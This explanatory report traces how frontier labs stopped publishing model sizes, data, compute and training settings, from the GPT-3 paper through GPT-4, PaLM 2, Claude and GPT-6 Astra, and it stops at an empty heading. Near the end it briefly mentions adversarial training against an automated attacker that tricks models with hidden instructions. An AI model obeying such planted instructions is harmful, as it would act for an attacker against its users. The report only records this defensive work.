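# How frontier AI labs stopped publishing the details of their models, and what that did to rivals' catch-up times

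## What did a paper on a large language model disclose in 2020?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers set up a network with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a huge amount of text through it, split into tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. After each batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The final values of the parameters are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

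Until about 2022, frontier labs, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, usually released a new model with a paper that set out its size, design, data and computing power. In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on its GPT-4 model that gave none of these details, and most other frontier labs have since published similar reports. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, compared the public documents for successive OpenAI models and found that the company shares less technical detail about the newer ones. Whether this slowed any rival down depends partly on how much the older papers had disclosed. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 is a good one to examine because GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type.

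### What a rival needs

A rival that wants to build a comparable model from scratch needs to know the architecture, which includes the type of network, the number of layers and the width (how many numbers represent each token as it passes through a layer). Together these determine the parameter count. The rival also needs hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for a training run. Two of these are the batch size, which is how many tokens the model processes between adjustments to its parameters, and the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. Training can break down if the learning rate is too high, and can waste money by progressing too slowly if it is too low. A lab can find good settings by trial, but each trial on a large model is expensive, so published settings that worked can save it money.

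Other inputs are harder to copy from a paper. The training data for a model like GPT-3 runs to hundreds of billions of tokens, which someone has to collect, clean and mix. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), which take large numbers of specialised chips to perform, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The rival also needs code that divides the work among the chips, and people who have done this before. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) describes running large clusters as a discipline of its own that requires dedicated staff. Hardware fails during training, and engineers often have to fix it by hand.

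Readers can therefore copy a learning rate straight from a paper, since it is one number. They can also learn how much compute to buy, though they still have to buy it. They can learn very little of the know-how this way.

### Open papers before GPT-3

Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, calls the open sharing of software and models "routine and expected" in the field. One example is the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built GPT-3 (the T stands for "transformer"). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives the equations for every part of the network. The training data were standard translation datasets, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English and German and 36 million for English and French. The paper also lists the hardware (one machine with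 eight Nvidia P100 chips), the training time (3.5 days for the larger version) and the formula for the learning rate. It includes a table of variants, including changes that made the model worse, and ends with a link to the training code. Anyone with eight chips could repeat the experiment, and a competitor could build on it.

The first notable departure from open publication came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, citing the danger that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

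Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time, which it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and four partner institutions studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

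Some researchers objected to OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2's weights, code and data. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, called it "the end of its love affair with open source". But the paper described the method, and students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing the result, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Withholding the weights had delayed replication by some months at most. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that once OpenAI had described the model and released its smaller versions, motivated people could reproduce the rest whether or not OpenAI released it.

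### What the GPT-3 paper contains

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) still followed the older custom of disclosing the method. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and takes in up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Its design is the same as GPT-2's except for one stated change to the pattern of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. Some layers use all the preceding text, while others mainly use a nearby stretch of it.

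A reader can check the parameter count against the other figures. Each layer has four square grids of parameters for attention, with sides equal to the width, and two grids, each four times as large, for the next processing step. That makes 12 × width² parameters per layer, or about 174 billion across all 96 layers (12 × 12,288² × 96). Most of the remaining parameters are in the grid that turns tokens into numbers.

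The paper also gives the hyperparameters, including a batch size of 3.2 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00006. An appendix describes how both change during training. The learning rate climbs over the first 375 million tokens, then falls along a cosine curve, reaching a tenth of its peak at 260 billion. The batch size starts at 32,000 tokens and grows to its full value over the first several billion. The appendix also lists the settings of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

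OpenAI also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, and published the same figures for each. A rival could practise on a cheap model first and see how the settings should change with size (the learning rate drops tenfold from the smallest model to the largest). OpenAI also reported that prediction error kept falling along a smooth curve as compute grew, over a range a hundred times wider than earlier work had covered. That curve may have been more useful than any of the settings to a company deciding whether to pay for a bigger run.

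On data, the paper has a table of sources. An epoch is one full pass through a source.

| Source | Share of training mix | Epochs | Size (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

Brown and colleagues took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut it to 570 gigabytes. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages from curated sources from raw web pages, kept mostly the pages that scored well, and removed near-duplicates. The appendix gives the classifier's features and the rule for keeping a page. They even reported that a bug had left some of the benchmark questions in the training text, and that retraining the model would have cost too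 much.

The paper gives less detail about Books1 and Books2, which make up 16% of the training mix. It says nothing about where they came from except that they are "internet-based books corpora". A rival could filter Common Crawl in much the same way and download Wikipedia, but it had to guess what the 67 billion tokens in those two datasets were.

### Working out the compute

The number of parameters and the number of training tokens, 300 billion for GPT-3, are enough to work out the training compute. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, four operations. So:

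training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. The rule omits some of the computation for attention, typically less than a tenth of the total for models of this kind. Researchers still use it. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for example, applies it to models of molecules.

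Readers needed both the parameter count and the token count to calculate the training compute. If OpenAI had published only the 300 billion tokens, a reader could not have told whether the run took 3 × 10²² FLOP, as it would for a model the size of the previous record holder (17 billion parameters), or ten times as much. If it had published only the 175 billion parameters, the model might, as far as a reader could tell, have been trained on a trillion tokens, which would have taken more than three times the compute. The compute figure alone doesn't reveal the other two either, since 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP is also enough to train a model half as large on twice as much text.

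The type of network matters as well. In a sparse model, only a fraction of the parameters process any one token, and the formula should count only those. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, cite Google's Switch Transformer, which has 1,500 billion parameters and uses about 0.1% of them per token. A reader who knew its size but not its architecture could overestimate the compute a thousandfold.

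Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the speed of each chip. Eight chips running for 3.5 days at 9.5 trillion operations per second come to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the figure in their paper. This method could not be used for GPT-3, because OpenAI published neither the number of chips nor the training time. If a lab also withholds the parameter and token counts, outsiders can't use either method. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, calculates the energy used to train GPT-3 from its published compute. According to a footnote in a later revision, GPT-4 is missing from the comparison because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training.

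### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without the weights, the training code or the assembled dataset. The paper's only hardware details are that the chips were Nvidia V100s in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft.

Without the missing hardware details, outsiders greatly underestimated the energy used to train GPT-3. *Carbontracker* (2020), published two months after the GPT-3 paper, took the compute figure, assumed the fastest V100 on sale running at its full rated speed, and estimated that training took 310 chips, 90 days and about 189 megawatt-hours of electricity. Patterson and colleagues later got measurements from OpenAI and put the energy at 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much. Most of the gap probably comes from the assumed speed, since chips in a real training run reach only part of their rated speed, depending on how well the engineers keep them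 busy. Patterson and colleagues endorsed an earlier proposal that papers state the number of chips and the training time, so researchers found these details lacking even when labs published more openly.

The paper is also briefest about that engineering. A few scattered sentences give OpenAI's general approach to splitting the model across chips, both within single operations and between layers, but not the details. Yet the list of contributions at the end credits one person with fast low-level GPU code, another with memory savings that allowed training entirely in half-precision numbers, two with an early version of the system for dividing the model, and six with tuning OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently. A rival could learn from this list that such work was necessary and which people to try to hire, but not how they had done it. Much of what later labs would benefit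 from keeping secret was already effectively secret in 2020 because nobody had written it up.

### Method, weights and access

Arguments about "openness" in AI often confuse publishing the method, releasing the weights and selling access, which give a rival different things. Besiroglu and colleagues note that published code makes a model cheaper to reproduce and that released weights make it cheaper still. A rival with the weights can run the model and train it further for its own purposes, but it doesn't learn from them what data or settings produced the model. A published method doesn't provide a working model, but it helps a rival with enough compute build the next one sooner.

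Selling access discloses the least about a model, because customers send text to the lab's servers and get text back without ever receiving the weights. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 this way through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), for both commercial and safety reasons (OpenAI, 2020). In September it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

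A lab can do any one of these without the others. In February 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's method but withheld the full model's weights and sold no access to it. In the summer of 2020 anyone could read GPT-3's learning rate for free and approved customers could use the model, but the public could not download it. OpenAI was already withholding its best model's weights three years before the GPT-4 report. That report changed how much OpenAI published about its methods, which is the change at issue here.

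## What did the labs stop disclosing, and when?

For nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper, papers on the largest models became more detailed. Then, within about a year, the labs began disclosing less. In April 2022 Google published the size of its best model, along with details of its data, its chips and how efficiently they ran. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023. Two months later, Google announced the successor to its 2022 model without giving the size or the amount of training data.

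### Fuller papers in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 DeepMind, Alphabet's London lab, announced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives the same kinds of detail about Gopher as OpenAI had given about GPT-3. It lists the model's 80 layers, width of 16,384, learning rate and batch size, gives the same details for five smaller models, and names the two changes DeepMind made to GPT-2's design.

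DeepMind disclosed more about its training data than OpenAI had. A table in its paper gives the size of six sources and their shares of the training mix: 48% from DeepMind's own collection of web pages, 27% from books, and the rest from a public web dataset, news, code and Wikipedia. About ten pages of the appendix explain how the team filtered the text and removed duplicates, and how much this improved the trained models.

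Rae and colleagues also described some of the engineering that OpenAI had left out. The parameters and the optimiser's records took up 2.5 terabytes of memory, while each core of Google's TPUs (its in-house alternative to GPUs) had 16 gigabytes. The paper names the techniques that made the model fit, such as recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and reports that dividing the work among the chips added only about 10% overhead. An appendix called "Lessons Learned" even describes a mistake the team made, which was to store the parameters in a 16-bit format to save memory. They later found that this reduced performance somewhat.

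DeepMind's next paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), was probably worth more to rivals than a description of any single model. It studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. OpenAI's earlier research on scaling had recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many labs followed that approach and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3.

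Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and analysed the results in three ways. In one of them they fitted a formula for the prediction error L, given the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text can't be predicted completely. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. All three analyses suggested increasing both in roughly equal proportion as compute grows. With ten times the compute, a lab would train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text.

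DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, beat it on a wide range of tests, and was cheaper to run because it was smaller. Any lab that read the paper could train a better model on the chips it already had, without paying for the 400 training runs.

Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that Google trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two large groups, and explains how Google divided the work within and between them. It gives utilisation, the share of the operations the chips could have performed at full speed that they actually performed, as 57.8%, and attributes this partly to a rearranged transformer layer that lets two steps run at the same time. Outsiders had no utilisation figure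 for GPT-3 when they estimated its energy use.

By June 2022 the labs had published enough for readers to compare their models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, training tokens and compute for models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. Of these, PaLM used the most compute, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's total. PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens give the same figure under the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. The published figures didn't always agree. For LaMDA, Google's conversation model, the paper lists 674 billion training tokens, about four times the 168 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues give.

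### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI began publishing less before GPT-4. It never wrote a main technical paper for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. Afridi and colleagues found the model family's documentation scattered across alignment research, product announcements and model pages.

GPT-4 did get a paper of its own, in March 2023. It was a technical report, a document that a lab publishes about its own model, usually without peer review and with as much or as little method as it chooses. In the section on scope, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as grounds for including "no further details about the architecture (including model size)". The same sentence goes on to exclude "hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar". Compared with the GPT-3 paper, this left the following gaps:

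- On architecture, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a "Transformer-style model" that accepts images as well as text. The number of layers, their width and the parameter count are all missing.
- On hardware there is nothing, not even the type of chip.
- On training compute there is no total.
- On data, OpenAI mentioned publicly available data, such as internet data, and data that it had licensed from other companies. It gave no table of sources, no token count and no description of the filtering.
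- On training method, OpenAI named two stages. The model first learned to predict the next token. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. It published no learning rate, batch size or other settings for either stage.

OpenAI did disclose a few facts about GPT-4's training data in the pages on test scores. It had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It had also accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks, so it dropped that benchmark from its results. Readers needed to know this to judge whether the scores were fair.

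Most of the report is about what GPT-4 can do. OpenAI tested the model on many professional and school exams, including a simulated bar exam, where it scored around the top 10% of test takers. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also released the software it used to run such tests. It attached a system card to the report, which is a document that covers a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards but need not explain how the lab built the model.

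The most technical part is a forecast. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their final prediction error:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final error, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. This prediction worked well too, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

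OpenAI published the form of the curve but not the fitted values of a, b and c. The chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, so a reader can see that one of the small models used a ten-thousandth as much, but not whether that was 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI also measured the error on its internal code, so rivals couldn't compare their own models on the same text. Competitors could learn from the forecast that the smooth improvement with scale had continued as far as GPT-4. They could learn much less about how to build training software that behaves so predictably, which OpenAI described as a large part of the project.

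OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with more third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It didn't name them or set a date. Any such sharing would have been private, so it's hard to tell from the public record whether it happened. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published more as a result. In 2026, Afridi and colleagues, working largely from OpenAI's own documents, still listed incomplete transparency about architecture and training among the limitations that had persisted through every generation of GPT.

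### An unconfirmed account of GPT-4's design

Four months after the GPT-4 report, the research firm SemiAnalysis offered its paying subscribers a description of what OpenAI had withheld, including the number of layers. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) attribute the description to "many sources" but name none. OpenAI has not confirmed it.

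Patel and Wong describe GPT-4 as a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters, and cite its speed and price as evidence that it is sparse. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has to load them all from memory each time. They calculate that even a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips couldn't run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second, roughly the speed they think a live assistant needs. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

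The argument is reasonable, but it shows that GPT-4 is sparse only if the model has a trillion parameters, and that figure comes from the unnamed sources. The same argument includes an estimate that an H100 server could run a dense model of around 300 billion parameters fast enough, so a GPT-4 of that size could be dense. For a sparse model, even a correct total parameter count would not have been enough to work out the training compute.

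### PaLM and PaLM 2

Google's two PaLM announcements make a cleaner comparison than GPT-3 and GPT-4 because they came only 13 months apart. In May 2023 Google said that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM, and that it had trained the model on 100 languages and used a "new technique" called "compute-optimal scaling". The name matches the subject of the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind had published more than a year earlier. Google would not disclose the model's size or the details of its training data.

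A week later, the CNBC article *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported PaLM 2's size and training data, which Google had not disclosed. According to internal documents, the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google declined to comment. CNBC also reported that Google and OpenAI both cited competition as their reason for withholding details. Google was reportedly tightening its internal rules on publishing research in the same period.

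If the leaked figures are right and the model is dense, PaLM 2 took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly three times as much as PaLM. Google accurately described PaLM 2 in public as smaller and more efficient, but a reader could easily have concluded that Google had used less compute to train it, when it had probably used far more.

Before the leak, a rival could have guessed that Google had trained PaLM 2 on more tokens per parameter than PaLM, but not how many more. Google trained PaLM on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. Anyone who had read Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper would have expected PaLM 2's ratio to be between those two or higher. By CNBC's figures, it was about 11.

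### Gemini, Claude and the later GPT models

Google mostly described the size of its next models by comparing them with others. When Gemini launched in December 2023, Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that it was the largest model Google DeepMind had helped make, but much cheaper to serve than the company's "prior, larger models". This doesn't establish whether Gemini was larger or smaller than PaLM. Two months later Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Fortune (2024) described as smaller than Gemini Ultra 1.0. Google did publish parameter counts of 1.8 and 3.25 billion for the two smallest versions of the first Gemini, which it had designed to run on phones.

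Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same month as the GPT-4 report, so there is no older, fuller Claude paper to compare with the current ones. Its main documents are system cards. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted version Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and text from other models. It says it cleaned the data by removing duplicates and by classification. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

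Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card, covers training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". The information customers need is easier to find than details of training. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the price ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens) and the speed gain over Fable 5.1 (up to 30%). Patel and Wong had also started from price and speed when they argued that GPT-4 was sparse.

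Afridi and colleagues note that, after GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-5 with system cards that focus on safety and deployment, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 have model pages that list what a developer needs, such as the maximum input length. OpenAI also began to hide part of its models' output in September 2024, when it released o1 without showing users the full reasoning behind its answers. It described GPT-5 as a system of a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them, so a single parameter count would no longer describe the product.

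The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not give the model's parameter count, the amount of training data or the compute used. One sentence states that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A short paragraph then explains that the model learned through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, and the section ends with a note on how to compare scores with those of older models.

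OpenAI was more open about hardware when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI disclosed less about the number of chips in the GPT-3 paper, but a chip count alone isn't enough to work out the compute.

### Exceptions: open weights and European law

Labs still publish the architecture when they release a model's weights, because nobody can run the weights without knowing how the layers fit together. In March 2024 xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a sparse model with 314 billion parameters, but not its training data. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (August 2025), its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, lists 36 layers and about 117 billion parameters for the larger version, with around 5 billion used for each token. The card is much less specific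 about the training data. These models weren't the companies' best, so the disclosures didn't reveal how they built their leading products.

The other exception comes from European law, which requires companies to publish a summary of the training data for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form with three size ranges for each type of data. OpenAI ticked the highest range every time: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

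The form contains some facts that the system card's training section lacks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, that it generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that it hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work. A competitor might find it useful to have confirmation that OpenAI trains new models partly on the output of older ones.

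The form still gives far less detail than the GPT-3 paper's table of sources. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say how much of the mix each source makes up. In the field for a summary of the most relevant website domains, OpenAI lists categories, such as research repositories and government resources. The top range, "more than 10 trillion", has no upper limit, so readers can't put it into the formula for compute. OpenAI states that the summary also covers later releases in the same model's life cycle, so updates such as GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, may not come with a new summary.

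### The disclosures side by side

The table covers what the labs themselves published, including launch announcements, and leaves out leaks and outside estimates.

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Data | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 96 layers, 12,288 wide | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens; five sources with shares | 3.14 × 10²³ | Nvidia V100s, number not given | Settings and schedules |
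| Gopher (December 2021) | 80 layers, 16,384 wide | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens; six sources with shares | 5.76 × 10²³ | TPU v3, up to 4,096 chips | Settings, schedules and lessons learned |
| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 80 layers, 8,192 wide | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | Same as Gopher | TPU v3 and v4 | Settings and a rule for choosing size and data |
| PaLM (April 2022) | Dense transformer with a rearranged layer | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens; types of source | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6,144 TPU v4 chips, 57.8% utilisation | Division of work among chips |
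| GPT-4 (March 2023) | "Transformer-style" | Withheld | Public and licensed; no amounts | Withheld | Withheld | Two stages named, no settings |
| PaLM 2 (May 2023) | No layer count or width | "Smaller" than PaLM | 100 languages; no total | No figure | No chip count | "Compute-optimal scaling" |
| gpt-oss, larger version (August 2025) | 36 layers, sparse | 117 billion | Trillions of tokens | No total | Nvidia H100s | Outline |
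| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Proprietary mix" | No figure | No chip count | Data cleaning named, no settings |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than 10 trillion text tokens; types of source | No figure | More than 100,000 GPUs | Reinforcement learning named, no settings |

The documents stayed long, but the space given to training data shrank. The Gopher paper has more than 110 pages, many of them already on test results and harmful output, but about ten cover the training data alone. The system card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has about one page on training data and process.

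Much of the added length is about risks that labs barely tested for in 2021, such as whether a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without help. Safety researchers can therefore learn much from the new documents that wasn't in the old papers. The GPT-6 Astra card also describes some training methods, but mainly ones meant to make the model safer, such as training it against an automated attacker that tries to trick it with hidden instructions. OpenAI reports that the model's resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

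## How did Google tighten its rules on publishing research?

Google left details of PaLM 2 and Gemini out of its announcements. Its researchers also write papers about methods that any competitor can apply to its own models. The transformer and Chinchilla papers are examples. Since early 2023, Google has reportedly made papers like these harder to publish too. DeepMind has confirmed that its policy changed, but Google has not published the rules. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from current and former employees who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

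### Hassabis on "freeloaders"

In January 2023, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told TIME that AI developers had to start thinking about "freeloaders". He meant "people who are reading but not contributing to that information base", including some countries he declined to name. TIME paraphrased him as suggesting that the industry's culture of open publication might soon need to end, but he didn't announce any rule.

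In the same interview, Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had earlier debated whether publishing the Chinchilla paper would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful models without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway in 2022. He said one reason was that "we weren't the only people to know" about the finding.

DeepMind was therefore already prepared to consider holding back a paper before ChatGPT came out, at least on safety grounds. The complaint about freeloaders is separate from safety, because it applies even to a rival that takes every precaution with its models if it reads DeepMind's papers and publishes nothing in return.

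### Products before papers

The first specific rule to become public dates from February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Researchers could publish AI papers only after Google had had a chance to build the findings into its products. The Washington Post reported the rule that May, citing people familiar with the meeting where Google announced it. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which summarises the Post's story, attributes the change partly to a concern that papers from Google Research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google Research had published several hundred AI studies since 2019.

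The concern had some basis, since OpenAI's GPT models use the transformer, which Google introduced in a 2017 paper. But that paper came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so a rule delaying it by a few months would still have left OpenAI plenty of time to use it.

How long the 2023 rule would delay a paper depends on how fast Google turns research into products. According to the Post, Google was also speeding up its product launches, which would shorten the wait. The reported wording leaves it unclear what happens to a finding that no product team wants. Google might let the researchers publish after deciding not to use it. On a stricter reading, the paper would never come out, which would especially hurt researchers working on ideas with no immediate commercial use.

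The evidence for this rule is reasonably good for an anonymous account, because the Post's sources described an announcement to staff, which other employees could have contradicted. The account is weaker evidence of how managers later applied the rule. Fox Business asked Google for comment, but its article includes no reply.

### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, an AI team within Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis became head of the combined lab. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist and, according to two anonymous sources, would no longer oversee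 large teams.

People inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as working on ideas without direct uses in Google's products. Alphabet had reported it under "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact. In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would report DeepMind under corporate costs instead, because its other businesses were now using the lab's technology.

This probably made publishing riskier for Google. A lab with few products loses little when a competitor uses its findings, but once DeepMind was building Google's main AI models, a paper on training language models could help another company sell a better model.

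ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, an article about later Financial Times reporting, traces DeepMind's policy change to the merger. The merger can't have started Google's overall shift, because the rule about products came two months earlier. It may have brought DeepMind's researchers under an approach that Google had already adopted. Hassabis's remarks in January suggest that DeepMind might have moved in the same direction without the merger.

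According to ITdaily, teams working on commercial Gemini products also have more access to resources than research teams. This can reduce publication even without a rule about papers, because researchers can't publish results from large experiments they lack the resources to run.

### The six-month embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Researchers also had to get several approvals before publishing (Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications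 to maintain AI edge*, 2025).

The accounts differ on how strict the embargo was. Nolan and Investing.com describe a six-month wait, but ITdaily says managers sometimes held papers for up to six months, in which case some may have come out much sooner. ITdaily also says DeepMind blocked other papers completely, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini.

The Chinchilla paper shows how much the two reported rules could differ. A six-month embargo would have delayed it from March 2022 to about September. If PaLM 2, announced in May 2023, was the first Google product to use the finding, a strict version of the 2023 rule would have delayed the paper by about 14 months. It isn't clear whether the embargo replaced the earlier rule or was added to it.

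Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to publish results that could help competitors or that showed Gemini's weaknesses next to models such as GPT-4. Only the first restriction is likely to affect how fast rivals catch up, because they may have to discover a withheld training technique independently. Withholding an unflattering comparison protects Gemini's reputation, but competitors lose little that would help them build a model, and they can usually test Gemini themselves. Customers and outside safety researchers lose more, because they may not have the means to run the same tests.

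Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that DeepMind did not want to seem hostile. This allegation is harder to interpret than the others because security researchers commonly delay publishing a flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it. Blocking such a paper permanently would go beyond that practice and would not protect Google's own methods.

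DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. ITdaily reports that it acknowledged the change of policy but said it still shared a lot of research. Investing.com reports that it also spoke of balancing research against strategic and competitive interests. Anonymous sources are therefore not the only evidence for a stricter policy, but they are still the only evidence for the length of the embargo, the number of approvals and the treatment of particular papers.

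Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers across industries would have less access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. But a successor to the Chinchilla paper would be more at risk than a project like AlphaFold. The reported embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI, and a method for predicting protein shapes wouldn't do much to help a rival improve a chatbot.

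### What outsiders can check

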